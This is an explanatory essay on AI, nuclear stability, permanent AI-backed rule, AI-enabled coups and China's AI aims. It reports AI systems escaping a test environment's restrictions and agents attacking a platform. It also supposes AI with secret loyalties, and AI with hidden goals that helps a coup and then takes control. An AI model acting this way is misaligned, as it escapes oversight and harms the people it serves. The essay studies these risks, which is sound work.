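Leaders act on what they believe about a rival's abilities, whether or not they are right. Karl Mueller points out in the Perry World House volume that fear of a disarming strike could drive a government to act even if the strike is technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel it had to attack first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its weapons. Researchers at RAND discussed in 2026 how the United States might reassure rivals that have this fear.

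A frightened government can protect its ability to retaliate in ways that make accidents more likely. It could let junior commanders launch weapons, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. The second policy is especially dangerous if the warning is wrong, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Governments could make these changes long before any country had a working first-strike capability.

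Governments might also hand more of the decision to machines. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. People may decide differently in a real crisis, but the finding suggests that automation could tempt states that want to bully others as well as those that fear attack.

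In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. This makes fully automatic launches less likely, but people in control can still make mistakes when AI gives them too much information and too little time. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that existing AI systems already create this danger.

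## Could AI-backed rule be made permanent?

A government that disarmed every rival would dominate the world, but that alone would not make its rule permanent. Earlier conquerors ruled vast territories that their heirs lost. To rule permanently, a government would have to remove nearly everything that brought past regimes down, and AI seems likely to help remove some of those causes much more than others.

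### How rulers lose power

Rulers fall when people revolt, when soldiers or officials stop obeying, when a succession goes wrong, when foreign enemies defeat them or when the money runs out. Several of these usually happen together. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, and even more informants. But the country was deep in debt, and the Soviet Union would no longer send troops to save the regime. On 9 October the security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march past them, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

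The people closest to a dictator are usually the most dangerous to him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only 11%. Often another dictator took over, so a ruler's fall did not always end the regime.

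AI that replaced soldiers and officials would therefore address a more common danger than surveillance of the public does. Soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives, and using drones would remove that risk for the ruler. If AI also did most of the country's work, a general strike would no longer cut off the government's revenue. AI might ease the problem of succession too, by helping medical researchers keep a ruler alive for longer or by enforcing his instructions after his death. It would remove the threat from foreign rivals only if the regime had already subdued them.

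### Caplan's argument

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government could last. He writes that such governments, including those of Russia, Germany and China, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. The rest served mainly to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of the state. A ruler who only wanted to keep power could therefore be much less violent than Stalin.

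The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" survived for less than 13 years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao. He asks whether this was inevitable or a lucky accident. If it was an accident, later rulers could learn from it.

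Caplan thinks the regimes' weak point was succession. According to a reader's summary on Econlib, his view is that Soviet leaders after Stalin gradually lost their nerve, until communism collapsed under Mikhail Gorbachev. Freer countries made this more likely. To keep up with them, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas and prosperity, which weakens their faith in the system. If it isolated those leaders to protect their faith, it would fall behind. A world government would escape this dilemma, because there would be no freer country to envy or compete with.

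North Korea is a difficult case for this theory. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, although neighbouring South Korea is much richer and freer. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland for part of his childhood, but he kept the system he inherited.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on Caplan's chapter to describe developments that could make totalitarian regimes more stable, including better surveillance and longer-lived leaders. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Caplan also suggests that a regime could use genetic tests to screen out people inclined to dissent. Genes predict an individual's politics poorly, and an AI that had read everything a candidate for office had written since childhood would probably predict them better.

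In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned in the post that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could persuade countries to accept a world government, which might then become totalitarian. One reader of the earlier extracts objected that a world government would have no foreign enemies, which dictators use to justify emergency powers, but it could find enemies at home, as Stalin did.

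### How low the risk would have to be

If a regime has the same risk p of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)^n. For a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, p has to be 1 − 0.5^(1/1000), or about 0.07%. Replacing 1,000 with the number of years a real regime lasted gives the yearly risk at which a regime would have a 50% chance of lasting that long.

| Length of rule | Yearly risk that gives an even chance of lasting that long |
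|---|---|
| 12 years (Nazi Germany) | 5.6% |
| 74 years (communist rule in Russia) | 0.93% |
| 623 years (the Ottoman dynasty) | 0.11% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| 1 million years | 0.00007% |

The Ottoman dynasty came fairly close to the thousand-year standard, but it did not preserve one set of aims. Soldiers overthrew several sultans, and the empire's laws and army changed enormously over six centuries. One of Caplan's readers offered ancient Egypt as an example of a state that lasted for thousands of years, but some 30 dynasties ruled it over roughly 3,000 years, or about a century each, and some of them were foreign.

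A regime with a 0.93% risk of ending each year would have about one chance in 12,000 of lasting a millennium. Caplan's 5% estimate therefore assumes a government far more stable than the Soviet one. For example, if a totalitarian world government had a 20% chance of emerging, it would then need a 25% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, which requires a yearly risk of about 0.14%.

History is a poor guide, though, if AI might change the risk drastically. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI makes little difference and a regime's yearly risk of falling stays at 1%, and a 10% chance that AI cuts it to 0.01%. The regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 9%, nearly all of which comes from the second possibility. Someone who averaged the two risks first would get 0.9% a year and conclude that the chance was only about 0.01%. Much depends on whether AI could realistically make the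 risk so small.

### Preserving a set of goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could, with high probability, pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, but do not predict that anyone will do it. The goals could be a dictator's, but they could also be a rule that nobody may ever become a dictator.

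The institution would first have to store its goals without losing any detail. Human memories fade and successors reinterpret what their founders wanted, but computers can copy digital information exactly and repair damage by comparing copies. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of an error in a given bit between checks. The chance that a majority vote picks the wrong value is then about three in a million with three copies, and about 35 in a trillion with seven.

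Preserving the words would not settle how they apply to new situations. A founder who banned private armies, for example, might have said nothing about private satellites. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could store whole minds, such as an AGI that fully understood the founder's goals or perhaps a detailed simulation of the founder's brain. When a hard case arose, the institution could run the stored mind, ask it for a ruling and then restore the original copy, so that the mind would not gradually change over centuries of use.

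AGI systems would also handle enforcement. They would check one another for changes in their goals, and copies in many places would let the institution survive a local disaster. Finnveden and colleagues assume that people can make AGI reliably pursue the goals they give it, and that no outside power is strong enough to destroy the institution. Both are large assumptions, and the dispute about decisive strategic advantage is over the second.

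To become permanent, an AI-backed regime would have to deal with almost every cause of collapse. Suppose a regime faced a 1% risk of collapse each year, made up of 0.6% from disloyal insiders, 0.2% from revolt, 0.15% from foreign rivals and 0.05% from everything else. If AI removed the risks from insiders and revolt, the regime would have a 14% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Removing the risk from foreign rivals as well would raise that to 61%. Even then, the regime would have practically no chance of lasting a million years unless it also cut the remaining 0.05% to a tiny fraction of that.

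Copies protect well against random damage but badly against a mistake that they all share. If every AI in the institution has the same design, one flaw could affect them all, and they would not detect it in one another. Using several different designs would reduce this danger, but the AIs might interpret the founder's wishes differently.

### The evidence from China

Today's AI cannot run an institution of that kind, but governments already use it to control people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the most careful study of whether this works, matched records of unrest in different parts of China with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI. It covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts of all kinds, according to ScienceBlog. Unrest led local police to buy more facial-recognition AI, especially in the following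 three months, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether AI bought by police reduces unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The weather affects whether people protest, but police do not choose it. Weather that favours protest caused less unrest in places whose police had bought more AI. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect wealth or a general enthusiasm for technology.

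Police forces that had bought more AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is modest evidence that AI can make a government less dependent on large numbers of officers who might refuse an order.

The purchases also helped the companies that supplied the AI. Two years after winning their first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, the companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for ordinary commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, at least, repression and innovation supported each other, whereas Caplan's dilemma assumes that a closed regime falls behind its freer rivals.

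Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. They studied local unrest over a few years, which is weak evidence about whether a regime will survive for decades. Their data on unrest also come from news reports, so some of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting, if places with more surveillance also silence journalists more effectively.

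In November 2022, protests against COVID restrictions spread across several Chinese cities despite camera surveillance. Police used surveillance to trace participants, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance made protest more dangerous but didn't prevent it, and the protesters may have got much of what they wanted.

Language models could extend surveillance from people's faces to everything they write. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users wanted help with proposals for monitoring tools. One proposed tool would have tracked the movements of Uyghurs. OpenAI could see the requests but not whether anyone built the tools.

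Repression can also spoil the data such systems need. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that frightened people hide their opinions, which leaves an AI with fewer examples of dissent to learn from. He found that AI censorship became less accurate the more censorship and repression had come before it. A government can partly solve this by training its AI on text from freer countries, but it would lose that source if it ruled the whole world.

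### Who would hold the power?

Permanent rule by "a state" could mean rule by a party, a family or one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought's summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters.

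Their argument starts from the premise that even dictators need other people's help. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. If he had commanded an AI force that simply obeyed him, the vote might never have taken place.

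Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that is loyal only to him. AI could also have a loyalty that its users do not know about. For example, the head of an AI company might train a model to serve him and then sell it to the army. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

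*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to power. Plotters could take over the existing armed forces, a private group could build an AI-controlled force of its own, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. The last might be the hardest to stop, because each step could look legal. In a one-party state, a leader could use the same methods against his colleagues and turn the party's rule into his own.

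A coup of this kind depends on the victims lacking comparable AI. Several companies now have models of similar quality, so exclusive access is difficult to get, although an intelligence explosion inside one company could change that within months. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. An army could also use AI that refuses illegal orders, and it might refuse them more reliably than a frightened conscript would. But somebody has to decide what the AI treats as illegal, and whoever controls its training could change that later.

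### An AI that replaces its rulers

A ruler who no longer needs human soldiers also loses their protection. If the AI that commands his army turns out to have different goals, nobody is left to defend him. If the AI then took his place, as Rendall and colleagues fear, its goals might be locked in instead of the ruler's.

A coup could make this more likely. Plotters would have to keep their AI away from auditors and from anyone in the company or government who might object, and these are the people most likely to notice a problem with it. The plotters would also be in a hurry. If the AI had hidden goals, it might help with the coup because success would give it control of the army.

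Training might fail to give the AI the ruler's goals, which weakens the argument for permanent human rule more than the argument for permanent rule of some kind. Finnveden and colleagues' argument requires AI that keeps its goals for millions of years. An AI that didn't share the ruler's goals could still have stable goals of its own and protect them with the same copies and checks.

### Errors, factions and change

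In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues doubt that the winner of an AI race would necessarily stay stable at home. They also quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who take the opposite view that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

Even very accurate surveillance would accuse many innocent people. Suppose a government watches a billion people, 10,000 of whom are plotting against it. Its AI catches 99% of the plotters and accuses only one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 9,900 plotters and about a million innocent people, so roughly 99% of the accusations would be false. A brutal government might punish them all anyway, but it would risk turning loyal citizens into enemies. A second, equally accurate check would cut the number of innocent people accused to about 1,000 if its mistakes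 were independent of the first's. The two checks would have to rely on different evidence, or they would tend to accuse the same innocent people.

A ruler would find the AI's errors about his own officials harder to correct. Officials who depended on the AI's approval would learn what it rewarded and behave accordingly, whatever they thought. Opponents could look for inputs that fool the AI, as attackers did with the Go program KataGo. The ruler might discover such a weakness only when his opponents used it.

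AI would not remove the struggle over who gives it orders. When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria controlled the secret police, which made him the most dangerous possible successor. The others united against him, and army officers arrested him less than four months later. Under AI-backed rule, whoever had access to the surveillance system would frighten colleagues in the same way. A ruler could program the AI to obey a chosen heir, but a rival would only have to win over the heir or change the program before the ruler died. If several leaders had to approve every important order, no single one could seize control, but they could deadlock in a crisis.

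Rulers also face changes they did not cause and may not understand, such as a new disease or an invention that makes their weapons obsolete. A regime that lets its leaders revise its goals can respond to these changes, but a later Gorbachev could use the same freedom to dismantle it. Forbidding revision would prevent this, but it would also stop the regime from correcting a founder's mistake. The stored minds that Finnveden and colleagues propose would help if the founder's goals were sound and only the circumstances had changed. If the founder had been wrong about something basic, such as how many people the land could feed, a faithful copy might need to see the evidence and change its mind, and restoring the original copy would then erase what it had learned.

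## Is China seeking world control through AI?

To gain lasting control of the world, a government would have to want it and have the means to get it. Arguments about China often treat what its leaders want, what the country is building, and what it could do if it pulled ahead in AI as one question, but the answers may differ. A government with limited aims might develop powerful AI for its factories and later find that it could dominate its neighbours, while one that wanted to rule the world might lack the chips it would need.

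### The case for alarm

The Chinese Communist Party allows no organised opposition and already uses AI to watch the population. This has had some success, according to the research on police facial recognition. Introvigne (2026), in *“Magnifica Humanitas” and Xi Jinping’s Thought on AI*, claims that no other country has built AI so deeply into state surveillance. He points out that the Central Party School's newspaper published a long essay on AI in May 2026 that did not discuss the dangers of surveillance.

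In the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, wrote that AI could detect changes in how groups think and feel, and that it was irreplaceable for keeping society stable. The council also wanted AI to support military command and weapons, and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The party has a strong hold over the companies that would build a Chinese superintelligence. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. After Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software, Chinese officials pushed domestic companies to match it, according to Mint (2026). A Chinese company that built a superintelligence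 could hardly refuse to share it with the government, and no independent court, free press or election would limit what the government did with it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the best-known arguments about China in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He described how an autocratic government could combine autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and an AI adviser that he called a "virtual Bismarck". China worried him most because it has strong AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He added that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims. Anthropic returned to the subject in a May 2026 paper on the outlook for 2028.

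In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if China took the lead in AI, America and every other country would be in serious danger. As quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to risk creating misaligned AI and, if they avoid it, to be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants companies in democracies to slow down by no more than their lead. With a three-month lead, they would have at most three months for extra safety work.

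Amodei's argument requires only that China could gain a large enough lead in AI and that its government might then abuse it. Evidence that Beijing has no plan to rule the world is reassuring about the present, but it doesn't show what a future leader would do with a weapon that nobody could resist.

### Where the story of a race comes from

The claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world came almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States, according to *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. He and three co-authors later studied how American technology companies had used the claim. One of the co-authors summarises the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

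American fears of losing an AI race grew sharply after the State Council's 2017 plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence suppliers used the same argument to ask for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, warned Congress that China was outspending America. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

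Investors and model developers have also benefited. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays on the race, and Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". It reproduces part of a March 2025 letter to the White House in which OpenAI cited competition with China while asking for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train its models on copyrighted material.

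These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they do not make the claims false. Some who warn about China also lose money by acting on their views. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Communist Party, although the chip export controls he supports also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Beijing has its own interests, since it wants those controls lifted. Mint reports that a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

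Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is also limited by what governments are willing to announce. Suppose someone starts with a 20% estimate that Beijing has a secret plan to gain world control through AI. A government with such a plan would hide it perhaps nine times out of ten, and a government without one would have nothing to announce. The lack of any announcement should then lower the estimate only slightly, to about 18% (0.2 × 0.9/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8)). A crash programme to build AGI would be harder to hide than a plan. Suppose a government with the plan would run a visible programme seven times out of ten, and one without it never would. If observers found no such programme, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 7%. China's AI projects and spending are therefore better evidence of its aims than the lack of an announcement.

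### What Beijing has committed itself to

The 2017 plan committed China to catching up with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025 and leading the world in theory, technology and applications by 2030. These goals are ambitious, but many governments want their country to lead an important industry. The council did not propose to stop other countries from having advanced AI, or to use China's lead to govern them.

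China's main AI policy since August 2025 has been "AI Plus", which aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists its six fields as science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants more than 70% of people or organisations to use AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The programme includes policing, so it could strengthen the party's control at home. In the international part, China promises open-source technology and help for poorer countries. Most of the targets concern how widely people use AI, and China could meet them without building a superintelligence.

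Xi Jinping gave his fullest recent account of China's position on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He compared AI to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily, in a passage quoted in 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the party journal *Qiushi*. The commentary explains that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, and he opposed stretching the concept of national security to put one country's safety above that of others, an apparent reference to American chip controls.

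In those remarks, Xi commits to human control as a principle, but he doesn't specify a test models must pass or a point at which development should stop. China's practical promises are modest. Over five years, it is to offer developing countries 5,000 AI training places and bring a weather-warning system to 30 countries. This could win China friends and customers, an ordinary aim of foreign aid.

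In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described AI as the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for great-power rivalry. He called for China to mobilise resources nationwide and rely on its own technology. He also wrote, in Cowhig's translation, that AI should serve the well-being of all humanity.

Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian report drawing on Newsweek, lists the six dangers Chen named. The first was that hostile forces could use AI to spread false or harmful messages that threaten the party's rule. The others were attacks on infrastructure, foreign spying, limits on technology exports, the difficulty of governing society and the use of AI in war. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction.

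Chen's fears are much like Western fears of China. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology and monopolise industry standards. This suggests Beijing wants to avoid being dominated, though a government can fear domination and still seek to dominate others. A security minister is also unlikely to publish plans for attacking other countries, so the article is better evidence of what worries him than of how China would behave if it were ahead.

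Chinese regulators addressed the risk of losing control of AI before Chen's article was published. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, supervised a safety framework in September 2024 that included the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. NDTV's *Explained* reports that the 2025 version added a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent. The regulator published another update in September 2026, warning that AI was getting better at deception.

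The party has since taken the danger more seriously in public. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published an article by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and even threaten human survival. The Chinese phrase for an intelligence explosion, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

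*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the language in Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* article the strongest about existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* is the party's leading theoretical journal, so the article probably reflects a view that senior officials consider acceptable. But it is not a law or an order to companies, and Qing Yuan does not call for development to slow down. Much of the article is about cooperation between countries and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, and blames unilateral export controls for reducing trust.

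Another writer on the *Qiushi* website, 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026), had made a similar argument in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*. The article cited the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety, but insisted that people must not respond by refusing to develop AI. In September the foreign ministry also warned about AI getting out of control while supporting its development. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Chinese officials have thus taken up the warnings about loss of control without accepting the American proposals to slow down.

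### Is China pursuing AGI?

The CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, by Jacob Stokes, examines this question through four interpretations of China's approach. It concludes that the approach is probably a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and it might never do so.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants both to make breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to spread AI through the economy. On this view, the two aims support each other because new models would improve factories and services, and the gains would pay for more research and strengthen the party's claim to rule well. The article traces official interest in AGI from a 2018 Politburo session led by Xi Jinping,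 through projects that Beijing and several provinces started from 2020, to the AI Plus plan.

Chan disagrees because he thinks Chinese policymakers want widespread use of AI rather than AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di Dongsheng also contrasts American hopes for a "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, with a Chinese preference for specialised systems that bring practical returns.

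Part of the disagreement is about what a Chinese phrase means. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. A mayor who announces a plan for it may mean a machine that can do almost any intellectual job, or just a language model that can help several local industries. A plan for that kind of language model would be poor evidence that China was racing to AGI.

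Chinese researchers who do want AGI may also expect to reach it through methods other than larger language models. American Affairs describes supporters of embodied AI, who doubt that larger models will be enough and think machines will become generally intelligent by learning from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. The government mentions embodied AI in its current five-year plan. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* found work on brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces among some 30 Chinese organisations it studied, and reports that China regards this research as a step towards general AI. Looking only for giant data centres could therefore miss part of the effort.

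Perhaps the most influential Chinese view, according to American Affairs, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. The first country to generate electricity did not gain control of the others. Leaders who hold this view would still want China to lead in AI, but they would have little reason to think that being first would let them rule the world. Aschenbrenner and others expect a much more sudden change, so they may be attributing to Beijing a plan that makes sense only if Chinese leaders share their beliefs about superintelligence.

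Some Chinese companies have ambitions well beyond the government's stated goals. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence. In the first stage, AI learns from human knowledge; in the second, it uses tools to carry out tasks for people; in the last, it learns directly from the physical world and improves itself until it surpasses humans. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

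Wu's roadmap commits only Alibaba to its ambition, not the Chinese government. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so he had a commercial reason to predict that customers would need much more of it. His speech did not include a plan for gaining power over other countries. The roadmap still matters because the party can direct Alibaba, and what the company builds for its customers could later be useful to the state.

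Other Chinese developers are working on AI that improves itself. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the company would focus on it for two years under the name "Touch High Project", Mint reports. He also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. jacquesthibs writes that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

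These projects weaken the claim that China isn't racing at all. The claim is better supported for government policy than for companies, which openly compete to build more general and more autonomous systems. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but have not yet accepted the idea of superintelligence, and warns that this could change quickly. In January, the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had already published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾 [Peng and Zeng], 2026), on why superintelligence was attracting attention around the world.

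### How far behind is China?

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones have shrunk. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, puts the gap at roughly two to three months in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 14 months. Researchers at Chinese laboratories are less confident, telling reporters that they still trail by months or more, according to Mint. In August the Chinese company Z.AI claimed to have matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws, which would put it only months behind in that field.

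The figures can differ because people measure different things. A comparison of released models leaves out systems that companies keep for internal use. A Chinese model might match an American one on a standard test but do worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. A model that learned from an American competitor's answers could catch up quickly, but this wouldn't show that its developer was ready to take the lead.

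China is further behind in computing power, and that gap may last longer. According to figures Segal reported, the United States had roughly five times as much as China in May 2025. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres, although the count depends on what qualifies as one and ignores their size. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, which they later increased. Alibaba originally planned to spend about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the average those four companies first announced.

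American controls have blocked or restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. An expert interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School thinks the controls have slowed China's leading language-model laboratories but may harm American interests in the long run. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a Chinese party journal in June 2026, 杨建磊 (Yang Jianlei, 2026) acknowledged that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign companies dominate the main software for building AI. He also regretted that Chinese researchers were better at improving existing methods than at inventing new ones.

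Yang is more optimistic about electricity and industry, and international figures support him.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2024 (terawatt-hours) | about 4,400 | about 10,100 |
| Share of world manufacturing output | about 17% | about 28% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 |

The robot figures, from the International Federation of Robotics, show that China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots that year. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* says the United States leads in software and AI agents, while China leads in physical AI such as robots. In a report for JPMorganChase, a bank's research centre says hardware is America's clearest advantage and China's advantage in energy is growing.

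Cheap electricity can partly make up for weaker chips. If a Chinese chip used twice as much electricity as an American one for the same calculation, China could still do as many calculations as America by using twice the electricity, provided it had enough chips.

China's strengths suit its policy of spreading AI through industry, while its shortage of chips makes it harder to pull ahead suddenly in superintelligence. This is some evidence that Beijing's policy reflects its circumstances as well as its beliefs. If Chinese companies got plenty of advanced chips, the government might focus more on AGI.

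### What could Beijing do with a lead?

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he thinks Amodei never explains how a Chinese lead would become military domination. A country could lead in one area, such as mathematics, robotics or cyberattacks, without leading in the others. Bauschard would judge the danger by whether an advantage works reliably outside tests, whether the other side can counter it, and how long it would last. A Chinese system that could disable American weapons before anyone noticed would be a serious threat, but a slightly higher score on a general AI test would not.

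He also points out that drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained people as well as software. America is therefore less likely to be able to dominate China just by building the best model. China already makes most of the world's small drones and has a very large industrial base, so it could probably turn better software into weapons faster than America could. That would make a Chinese lead in models more dangerous, though the chips make such a lead less likely.

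Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that a Chinese AI would stay obedient. This is somewhat unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and discusses military domination as the outcome if they avoided it. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks is harder to defend after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chinese systems have had similar problems. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV.

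A lead in AI could also give Beijing influence without force. Di compares China's release of open AI models to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which communist forces won over rural areas before taking the cities. In this comparison, the countryside is the developing countries that adopt Chinese technology. They might come to depend on Chinese companies for updates and equipment, and the models might give their citizens answers that favour the Communist Party. But once a government has downloaded an open model, it can run and change it without China's permission, so open models give Beijing less control than a closed service would.

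China's known territorial aims are much narrower than control of the world. It claims Taiwan, most of the South China Sea and land along its border with India, and its leaders regularly promise never to seek hegemony. China could make that promise whatever its intentions, so its territorial claims, which it has backed with heavy spending on ships, missiles and bases, are better evidence of its aims. An advantage in AI-controlled drones could help China invade or blockade Taiwan long before it could disarm the United States. Either would be a catastrophe for the people of Taiwan, even if China had no further aims.

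## What does the fear of domination lead states to do?

A government that only wants to be safe can still help start a race for world domination. If it fears that a rival will build superintelligence first, it may try to build it sooner, and the rival cannot reliably tell this from an attempt to dominate. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safe make other states less safe, so they respond in kind.

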